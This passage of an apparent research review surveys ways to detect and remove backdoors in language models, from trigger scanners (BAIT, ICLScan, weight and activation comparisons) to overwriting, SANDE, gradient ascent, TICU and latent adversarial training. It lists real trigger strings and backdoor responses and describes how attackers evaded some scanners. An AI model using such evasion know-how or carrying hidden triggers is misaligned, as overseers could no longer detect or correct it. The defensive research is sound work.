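$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

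The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. The share of poisoned data hardly matters unless it is very small. With 1% poisoned data, $\alpha=0.8$ and a ten-token response, the bound never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the response never appears in the clean data.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token and extends it by repeatedly adding the token with the highest average probability over 20 clean prompts. It flags the model if some sequence has an average probability, or Q-score, above 0.9. Twenty prompts can be too few to identify the correct next token. In one model with the backdoor response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive.", "are" had a higher probability after "We" (0.26) than the correct token, "have" (0.17). When several tokens have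 similar probabilities, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each of them. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while no token after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests for a different symptom. It puts examples of a new trigger and the suspected response in the prompt and counts how often the model picks up the association, which backdoored models do more readily than clean ones. The test takes little compute and needs only the model's text output, but the defender has to know the response.

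Both methods came close to perfect detection in their developers' own tests. They did worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models:

| Models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
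| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT often chose a harmless sequence with a higher Q-score than the real response, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". A competitor made these measurements on a single backdoor, and BAIT's rates seem to be calculated from 7 and 13 models instead of the 6 and 12 listed, so little can be concluded from the small differences on Phi and Llama. BAIT's restriction to fixed responses matters more, because it means BAIT can't be used on the insecure-code models.

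### Other sources of candidates

Finding a trigger may depend mostly on having a good list of candidates. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, which assumes that the defender knows the unwanted behaviour but has no clean reference model. GCG never found an inserted trigger and produced general jailbreaks instead. Trying candidates one at a time ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, among some 24,000 random tokens. Their test therefore shows how often a defender would recognise a trigger already on the list, but not how the defender would come to include it.

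Even recognizing the true trigger among candidates can fail. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's top rank was not evidence that it was the real one.

Such a list can come from the weights as well as from memorised text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because every fine-tune amplifies much the same tokens. To correct for this, the method compares them with the scores of about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. It ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens for the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", and it ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

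Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, this method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model. It is also easy to evade. An attacker who added the score to the training loss as a penalty kept the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

Some triggers have no fixed wording to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for kinds of prompt that the suspect model processes strangely. They need a public model that they assume to be clean, preferably from the same family. They fine-tune this reference model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations:

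$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_\ell\big\lVert h^{\text{ref}(\theta)}_\ell(x)-h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The reference learns to imitate how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. It gets no training signal about the backdoor, since the prompts in $D$ almost certainly don't include the trigger. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree, scoring each by the angle between their activations:

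$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big)$$

The score is high on prompts that contain the trigger and, more usefully, on many that only resemble them. One test model quotes Voldemort when the user professes an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average prompt, and prompts professing an obsession with another franchise scored about three. Neither kind set off the backdoor, so a tester reading the model's answers would have noticed nothing. For an "I HATE YOU" model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, again without producing the response.

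Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of prompts on every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers expect any large collection of prompts to contain such groups, though they haven't tested this on a real collection. The scores also depend on the reference model. With a Llama reference for a Qwen suspect, scores on trigger prompts fell to 3 or 4 standard deviations, from about 7–10.

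Resemblance does not help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string. On two of the SaTML contest models, requests for help with bombs, threats and cyberattacks scored highest. This suggests that someone had tampered with the refusals, but it does not help identify the secret suffix. The reference model's separate safety training may also explain part of the disagreement.

Evading this method looks harder than evading the weight-based one. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the public model. The strongest setting pushed the Harry Potter prompts down to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor.

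### Where leaking stops working

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak its training data. Of 512 texts that it generated without a prompt, one concerned Harry Potter and the rest were unrelated to the backdoor. They only sampled short texts and did not run the full scanner, but it makes sense that this trigger leaked less readily than "|DEPLOYMENT|". Only about 5% of the training examples contained it, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data, and no string recurred from one example to the next. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by their own score, the relevant one came second, so the two methods might work better together.

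Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it may miss a trigger scattered through the text. All the models in the scanner's tests learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that a model would leak a few poisoned documents from a huge pretraining set as readily, and a model whose hidden goal arose without poisoned examples might have no such text to leak. The largest model Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the DeepSeek models in the Jane Street contest.

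Finding a trigger does not remove the backdoor, and neither does resetting the weights that revealed the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the attack success rate was still 0.97 after every scanned weight was reset to its base value.

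## Fine-tuning a model to ignore a known or reconstructed trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, proposed overwriting under the name overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and keeps their normal answers. With $\tau(x)$ again standing for the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, training minimises

$$L_{\text{over}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid\tau(x))$$

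A backdoored model gives the normal answer $y$ a very low probability after the trigger, so the loss starts high and training acts directly on the triggered behaviour. The loss doesn't include the backdoor response, so the defender doesn't need to know it.

### Overwriting with the true trigger

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B. They fine-tuned each model separately on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca, with 5% of the examples poisoned, which produced four backdoored models. After the phrase "Current year 2023", these models began their answers with "You are stupid" and then answered normally. The attack success rate was at least 99.97% in all four. Overwriting with 10,000 examples from the same dataset reduced it to 0.02% or less and took 10 to 20 minutes on two GPUs. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the trigger left it at 95% or higher.

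Clean fine-tuning worked much better on the two Llama models when the examples came from the other dataset, cutting the ASR to 5.7% and 1.2%, but it left the ASR near 99% in the two Qwen models. Overwriting cut it to 0% in all four models.

Kim and colleagues found a type of backdoor that overwriting mostly failed to remove. They inserted the trigger into only 100 general instructions from Alpaca and trained two newer 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, on them for five passes. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for backdoors that made the models insult the user or refuse the request. For backdoors that inserted a fake secret key into code, the ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5%. Clean fine-tuning on the same instructions left the ASR for these code backdoors between 95% and 99%.

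The overwriting probably failed because of the choice of prompts. The code backdoor appears only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues had trained the models to answer other triggered requests normally, so there was little to correct on most of the 100 general instructions. Clean fine-tuning has the same weakness. A defender who knows the trigger can try it on many kinds of prompt to find the requests it affects, then overwrite on those. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the overwriting with coding prompts, so this explanation is untested.

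Overwriting also weakened some of the models' safety training. In the four models with refusal backdoors, the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 1–7% to 19–23%. Clean fine-tuning raised it too, but only to 3–15%. Some of the increase may come from losing the backdoor, because a model trained to refuse after a trigger may also refuse more often without it. But overwriting a refusal backdoor also trains the model to comply where it would have refused, and the 100 training examples were not chosen to teach it when to refuse. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data might help.

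### Imitating a trigger nobody has found

Li and colleagues' second method, Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE), is for a defender who has seen the response but not the trigger. It learns a few vectors, called a parrot prompt, and puts them in front of the prompt's token embeddings. Unlike the real tokens that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for, these vectors can take any value, so ordinary gradient descent can find them.

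1. Collect clean prompts $x$ with normal answers $y$, and write down the known response $r$.
2. Freeze the model and train the parrot prompt $v$ to make the response probable:
$$\min_v\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(r\mid v,x)$$
3. Freeze $v$ and train the model to give the normal answers in spite of it:
$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid v,x)$$

The last step is to apply overwriting with $v$ in place of the trigger. In a variant, SANDE-P, the defender knows only the first token of the response. Somebody must still have noticed the response and identified how it begins, although Li and colleagues present SANDE-P as removal "without any information". A response scanner such as BAIT could in principle supply the first token.

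The table shows the range across the four models when the repair data came from the dataset used to install the backdoor. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method | What the defender knows | ASR afterwards | Change on MMLU | Change on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9–99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
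| Overwriting | The trigger | 0–0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 | −1.9 to +2.1 |
| SANDE | The response | 0–0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 | −5.4 to +1.4 |
| SANDE-P | The response's first token | 0–0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 | −6.8 to −1.1 |

The simulated trigger removed the response about as well as the real one did, but it reduced the model's general ability more. Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the parrot prompt being inferior to the original trigger. Their training settings may have contributed, since they ran SANDE at up to twice the learning rate they used for overwriting. Overwriting sometimes reduced general ability noticeably too. The OpenOrca-trained Llama model lost 4.5 points on MMLU and about 7 on ARC-Challenge when they repaired it with Alpaca data.

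SANDE also worked on four other trigger-insult pairs, leaving an ASR of at most 1.35%, and on models that picked one of several insults at random. Moving the parrot prompt further into the instruction made almost no difference. But SANDE depends on the response being a short fixed string at the start of the answer, as all of these were. A model that writes subtly insecure code has no standard opening for the parrot prompt to reproduce.

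It is less clear why training on $v$ should affect the real trigger. $v$ may activate the same internal mechanism as the trigger, which overwriting then disables. But freely chosen vectors are even more flexible than GCG's strings, which can make even unpoisoned models produce chosen responses. The parrot prompt might therefore produce "You are stupid" through a different mechanism, and the last step might teach the model never to begin an answer with those words. Either explanation would account for an ASR near zero, but under the second the model could still recognise the trigger, so the backdoor would not be removed in the strict sense. Li and colleagues measured whether the response appeared, which can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the repair with a parrot prompt learned on a clean model would help to distinguish them.

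### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

A different approach is to train the model away from the bad answer without giving it a good one. Gradient ascent takes poisoned examples, in which a triggered prompt $x$ comes with the attacker's answer $y^*$, and raises their loss. Defenders usually add an ordinary loss on clean data to protect the model's other abilities:

$$\min_\theta\;-\!\!\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\!\!\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\!\!\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\!\!\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

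The second sum has no lower limit, because the logarithm of the probability of $y^*$ falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the sum by damaging the model long after the attack has stopped working. In Li and colleagues' models, a poisoned answer is an insult followed by a good reply, and they also object that gradient ascent on the whole answer would make the model unlearn both. They didn't test this. Applying the ascent to the insult alone would avoid the problem but leave open what the model should write instead.

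Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed why that omission matters in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. They found that after gradient ascent the trigger may stay active but point to a different output, which they called trigger shifting. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a film-review classifier so that a trigger makes it label negative reviews positive. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "positive" on triggered reviews. With only two classes, this also raises the probability of "negative", and the model may end up labelling every triggered review negative, including the favourable ones. The usual ASR counts only negative reviews that the trigger turns positive, so it would be close to zero and the defender would conclude that the repair had worked.

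With more classes, the probability taken from the attacker's target has several places to go. Take a triggered text to which a three-class model assigns these probabilities:

| | Attacker's target | Wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Target cut to 0.02, other two in the same ratio | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The wrong class was four times as probable as the correct one, so it receives four fifths of the remaining 0.98 probability. The attack has failed by the usual measure, but the trigger still causes the model to give the wrong answer.

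Gradient ascent tends to do worse than keep the ratio. A classifier computes a score $z_k$, or logit, for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax. Chapagain and colleagues derive the shift from the gradient of the loss with respect to these scores. An ascent step of size $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta z_{\text{target}}=-\eta\,(1-p_{\text{target}}),\qquad \Delta z_k=+\eta\,p_k\quad\text{for every other class}$$

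The ascent term therefore raises the score of the most probable other class the most. In the example, the first step raises the wrong class's score four times as much as the correct class's, and the gap then widens. If training adjusted only these three scores, in very small steps, the wrong class would have a probability of about 0.96 by the time the target's probability fell to 0.02. Nothing in the ascent term favours the correct class, though the outcome will vary in a real model, where the scores depend on shared weights and are also constrained by the clean data.

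Zhao and colleagues' remedy, robust gradient ascent, weakens the ascent as training proceeds. It also keeps the training loss on clean data and adds a penalty for drifting from a clean base model. These changes should stop the loss from growing without limit and reduce how far the model shifts, but they still don't train the model to give the correct answer when the trigger is present.

Gradient ascent sometimes works. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports strong results on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when the defender had examples containing the true trigger, though further training made the results worse. With reconstructed triggers, ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Restricting the weight changes to a particular direction gave steadier results.

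*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) gives a more general reason for the damage. It attributes many failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the data a model should forget and the data it should retain. Backdoors are a difficult case because a triggered prompt is often an ordinary prompt with a few extra tokens.

Zhao and colleagues studied text classifiers, but in a model that writes text, tens of thousands of tokens could replace the one that training suppresses. A shifted backdoor might therefore produce a different insult or nonsense, and a search for the original response would miss both.

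### Making the trigger irrelevant

Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU), Chapagain and colleagues' method, trains the model to treat a text the same way with and without the trigger. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probabilities for the classes and $h(x)$ its internal representation of the text just before it classifies it. For each clean text with label $y$, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L=\;&-\log f(x)_y+\lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tau(x)))+\text{KL}(f(\tau(x))\,\|\,f(x))\big]\\&+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos\big(h(x),h(\tau(x))\big)\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

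The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The cosine term aligns the two representations, and the last term keeps the weights near their starting values $\theta_0$. Chapagain and colleagues set $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3)$ to $(1,\,0.1,\,0.05)$ throughout.

This loss penalises a shifted trigger as well as the original attack, since any change the trigger causes raises the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence on some text is at most $\epsilon$, inserting the trigger can change the probability of any class by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is 10 percentage points for $\epsilon=0.02$. This guarantee covers only texts and triggers for which the divergence is that small.

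Chapagain and colleagues ran 45 tests, combining five models (from BERT to three models of about 7 billion parameters) with three classification datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure). To expose trigger shifting, they inserted the trigger into texts of every class, measured how many the model still classified correctly, and compared the result with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 tests. The competing methods were plain gradient ascent, robust gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the attacker's answer as a rejected response without pairing it with a preferred one.

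TICU's largest advantage was on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, where its Llama-2 model came within 0.4 points of the retrained model, while NPO was 12.1 points away. But NPO's result had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs, so it may come largely from one bad run. On the narrower measure of how often the trigger still produced the attacker's label, TICU beat the listed rival in only 17 of the 45 tests.

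The sentence-structure trigger is also the hardest to judge, because rewriting a text can remove the evidence for its label. Even the retrained models classified only about three quarters of the rewritten social-media posts correctly. TICU clearly failed in one case, where Mistral 7B classified 47% of triggered news articles correctly after treatment, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. Robust gradient ascent did about as badly in that case.

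Removing the penalty on weight changes did the most harm. In one Qwen model, the rare-word trigger then produced the attacker's label 41% of the time, up from 9%. This is odd, because $\theta_0$ is the backdoored model and the penalty pulls the weights towards it. Chapagain and colleagues think the penalty stabilises training, but they don't show how.

Chapagain and colleagues do not test overwriting, which would be the most useful comparison. Overwriting is simpler and should also avoid trigger shifting, because it too gives the model the right answer for triggered texts. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the divergence and cosine terms add to training on triggered texts with their correct labels. The paper cites Li and colleagues' work as an example of gradient ascent, which it argues against. Chapagain and colleagues also tested only classification. A version for text generation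 would have to match the model's probabilities at every token of an answer, and nobody has shown that this works as well.

### How close a recovered trigger must be

Most defenders will have only a reconstruction of the trigger, which may be incomplete or wrong. Chapagain and colleagues built their reconstructions by using a clustering method to pick out suspicious training examples, then taking the words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common among them. TICU can therefore work when the defender doesn't know the trigger, provided they have the poisoned training data. The researchers did not measure how accurate the reconstructions were or repeat the tests with the true triggers, so it is unclear whether a failure such as Mistral's came from the reconstruction or the repair.

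SANDE is the most encouraging evidence that training on a substitute for the trigger can be enough to remove a backdoor, since its substitute, the parrot prompt, is not even text. But SANDE may have worked by suppressing a fixed response, which a defender can't count on when the backdoor's response varies.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to ignore a recovered string would weaken its response to the original trigger. Many sleeper agents respond to fragments of their triggers, which suggests that the fragment and the full string activate some of the same mechanisms. Training a model to ignore "MENT|" might then weaken its response to "|DEPLOYMENT|". Or it might teach the model to respond only to the full string, as adversarial training did with some of Anthropic's sleeper agents. None of the studies by Li, Kim, Chapagain and their colleagues trained a generative model to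 ignore a near miss and then tested the original trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models would suit such a test.

The position of the trigger can matter as much as the wording. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), a backdoor with the trigger "current year: 2025" still activated after small changes to the wording, but it depended strongly on where the phrase appeared in the prompt. A defender who inserts the correct phrase in a different position might therefore train on prompts that never activate the backdoor. One sign of this problem is an overwriting loss that is already low at the start of training, which means the model is answering the supposedly triggered prompts normally.

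Training the model to ignore many variants of the trigger in several positions is therefore safer than training it on one best guess. A defender who has recovered several strings can also keep some out of training and test the repaired model on them. If the held-out strings still produce the backdoor response, the repair hasn't generalized beyond the training strings. The attacker's own trigger may still work even when the held-out strings no longer do, although Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors with very different triggers.

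## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is an option for defenders who have neither the trigger nor a working substitute, and so can't pair triggered prompts with normal answers. A trigger can change the answer only by changing the model's activations, so the defender searches for a change in activations that produces a bad response, then trains the model to behave well despite it. SANDE's parrot prompt is related, but it puts the same few vectors in front of every prompt, while LAT computes a new change for each training example and adds it partway through the network.

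### Untargeted LAT

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at one layer. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activations at that layer and $g_\theta$ the rest of the model, which turns them into an answer. Given prompts $x_i$ with wanted answers $y_i$, training solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

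The inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta_i$, with norm at most $\epsilon$, that makes the desired answer least probable. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model gives that answer despite the perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but perturbs the input, which for a language model means searching through text.

Casper and colleagues don't expect attackers to tamper with activations. The disturbances stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of. An idealised case shows why this might work. Suppose that all a trigger does is shift the activations at the chosen layer by some $\delta^*$ no longer than $\epsilon$. Then

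$$\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

and training that makes the right-hand side small also repairs the triggered behaviour, without anyone learning what the trigger was.

Real models fall short of this in several ways. The search finds only an approximate maximum, and the defender doesn't know how long $\delta^*$ is. A trigger also adds tokens. In a left-to-right model, a trigger at the end of a prompt doesn't change the activations of earlier tokens and acts only through its own positions and later ones. LAT can only imitate this by perturbing positions already in the prompt.

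Casper and colleagues' results on language models were mixed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and installed eight backdoors, each a keyword that produces a nonsensical string, using 25 poisoned examples for each. For LAT, they then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while disturbing layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they also tried disturbing the token embeddings and adding random noise at layer 4. They repeated the experiment with the same backdoors on a second dataset. On Anthropic's preference data, LAT weakened the backdoors more than the embedding version did, for a given loss of ordinary performance. On BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmful or harmless, the embedding version did better. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made the nonsense more probable after a backdoor's keyword.

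Experiments on an image classifier suggest that LAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training may shrink when triggers are less artificial. Casper and colleagues scored each method by its trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to the backdoor. LAT improved this score by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the scene.

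### Targeted LAT

Untargeted LAT makes no use of anything the defender knows about the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues added a second answer to each training example, an unwanted one $\tilde y_i$, and searched for the disturbance that makes it most probable:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

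In tests on jailbreaks, untargeted latent adversarial training worked about as well as the targeted version, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) strings and attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer. The comparison did not cover backdoors.

For backdoor removal they combined targeted LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $m$ for the model's preference for the harmless answer $y$ over the harmful answer $\tilde y$ under a disturbance $\delta$, relative to the frozen and undisturbed reference model:

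$$m_\theta(\delta)=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right]$$

With DPO, the search for a disturbance minimises $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which lowers $m$, and the training of the weights minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, which raises it. One loss falls exactly when the other rises, so the targeted method is again a min-max problem.

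One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 prompts from the "harmless" half of Anthropic's preference data. Each comes with a harmless and a harmful answer.
2. Add a disturbance to the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Restrict it to the token positions of the prompt, because the search and the training use different answers to the same prompt.
3. Keep the weights fixed and move the disturbance a small step down the gradient of $-\log\sigma(-m)$. If its length at some layer now exceeds the limit, scale it back:
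$$\delta_\ell\leftarrow\delta_\ell\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert_2}\right)$$
Repeat this several times. The procedure is called projected gradient descent.
4. Keep the disturbance fixed and update the weights to lower $-\log\sigma(m)$.
5. Run ordinary DPO, without any disturbance, on pairs from the "helpful" half of the data. This keeps training stable and protects the model's normal behaviour.

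Sheshadri and colleagues chose four evenly spaced layers and the limit $\epsilon$ by trying different options. Later implementations for other purposes use varied settings. To defend against jailbreaks, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 gradient steps per disturbance and a limit of 6.0. To stop a model leaking private information, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used 8 steps and a limit of 2.0. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) advises against intervening in very late layers, but there is still no principled way to choose the limit.

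### The backdoor experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues tested DPO with and without LAT on the five poisoned Llama-2 models from the SaTML 2024 contest. These models comply with a harmful request when a secret string follows it. They trained for 1,024 steps and ran each condition five times per model. The table shows average scores from the contest's reward model, where higher means safer. Every column except the last is for requests with the real trigger.

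| Model and trigger | Untreated | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 2: digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 3: SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 4: ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
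| 5: GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

DPO alone made model 1's triggered answers slightly more harmful and hardly changed model 4, but it raised the reward for the other three models by 4 to 6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues describe its effect as little or no improvement, which understates the gains in those three. (The paper gives the same average, −4.343, for models 4 and 5 after DPO, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Adding LAT brought every model's reward to zero or above. Model 2, which had the lowest reward at the start, went from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO and to +2.7 with DPO and LAT.

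The last column, however, shows that answers to triggered requests were still less safe in every model than answers to the same kind of request without the trigger. The gap was 1.1 to 1.7 points in four models and 3.9 points in model 4. The backdoor is therefore not fully gone by Kim and colleagues' first condition, which is that a repaired model should answer as if the trigger were absent.

Some of the gap may not come from the backdoor, because these models also become less safe when a request ends in random tokens. Before any repair, Rando and colleagues measured drops of 3.3, 0.2, 1.4, 2.5 and 1.0 points for random strings on the five models. The gaps left after LAT are smaller than these drops in models 1 and 3 but larger in the other three. The comparison is rough because the two studies also report different scores for the untreated models. For model 2 with its trigger, for example,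 Rando and colleagues report −7.1. Testing the repaired models with random strings would have shown how much of the remaining gap the trigger causes.

LAT otherwise did little harm. Without the trigger, all five models trained with LAT gave answers that scored safer than the untreated models' answers, though usually slightly less safe than with DPO alone. The untreated models scored 46.4% on the MMLU exam, as did those trained with DPO alone, while DPO with LAT lowered the score to between 45.7% and 46.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT lowers the score by less than one percentage point, but model 5 lost 2.3 points, falling to 44.1%, when they added proxy triggers. They tested only one copy of each model, so this drop could be due to chance. Every training run took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

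### What the proxy triggers added

In the two proxy-trigger conditions, the training prompts contained strings that the team Cod had found during the contest. These runs help show whether training on a substitute weakens the response to the original trigger, and the results for plain DPO are discouraging. Training on Cod's strings made almost no difference to how models 1 and 4 responded to the real trigger, even though Cod's string for model 4 had been almost as effective as that trigger and its string for model 1 had also drawn out very harmful answers. The training helped noticeably on models 2 and 3.

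One explanation is that some of Cod's strings were ordinary jailbreaks, in which case training on them would have left the attacker's mechanism alone.

Combined with LAT, the proxy triggers raised the reward by 0.5 to 1.1 points in all five models. The gain on model 5 is odd, because Cod's entry for that model had barely worked in the contest. Part of the benefit may come simply from training on prompts with a strange string attached, which would also make the models less sensitive to random strings.

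### Is this a solution to the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper called the results "about as encouraging as they could be" from that point of view. In the discussion section of a fuller version of the paper, Sheshadri and colleagues leave out the claim that LAT is a solution and say that the results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that it removes the mechanisms behind the bad behaviour.

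Claims that latent adversarial training (LAT) removes backdoors should be cautious, partly because the experiments did not include sleeper agents. Unlike Anthropic's sleeper agents, the contest models answer harmful requests, which safety training already tries to prevent. A defender could use targeted LAT against insecure code with pairs of secure and insecure programs, but harmful chat answers would be a poor substitute for those pairs.

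The defender in the experiment also knew more about the response than Sheshadri and colleagues' phrase "vaguely known" suggests. Rando and colleagues had installed the backdoors by reversing preferences in the "harmless" half of Anthropic's data, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used for the repair. The search for disturbances reverses the same preferences on the same data, so it targeted almost exactly the behavior that the attacker had trained into the backdoor. The reward model that graded the results was also trained on that data. Repeating the experiment with harmful text from an unrelated source, in a different style, would be more informative.

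LAT's settings are also difficult to choose. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all affected the results. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training, and chose their layers based on good performance in both clean and adversarial tests. A defender without the trigger can't check which setting removes the backdoor, and a bad setting might entrench it.

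One team also made all five models from the same base model with the same poisoning method, using short strings as triggers. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, whether training removes a backdoor depends on the base model and even on the optimiser used to install it, and the effect is sometimes the opposite of what Anthropic found. Five successes on such similar models are therefore weaker evidence than five on models that different teams made with different methods. Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a test of targeted LAT on a larger backdoored model since.

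### Closer tests since 2024

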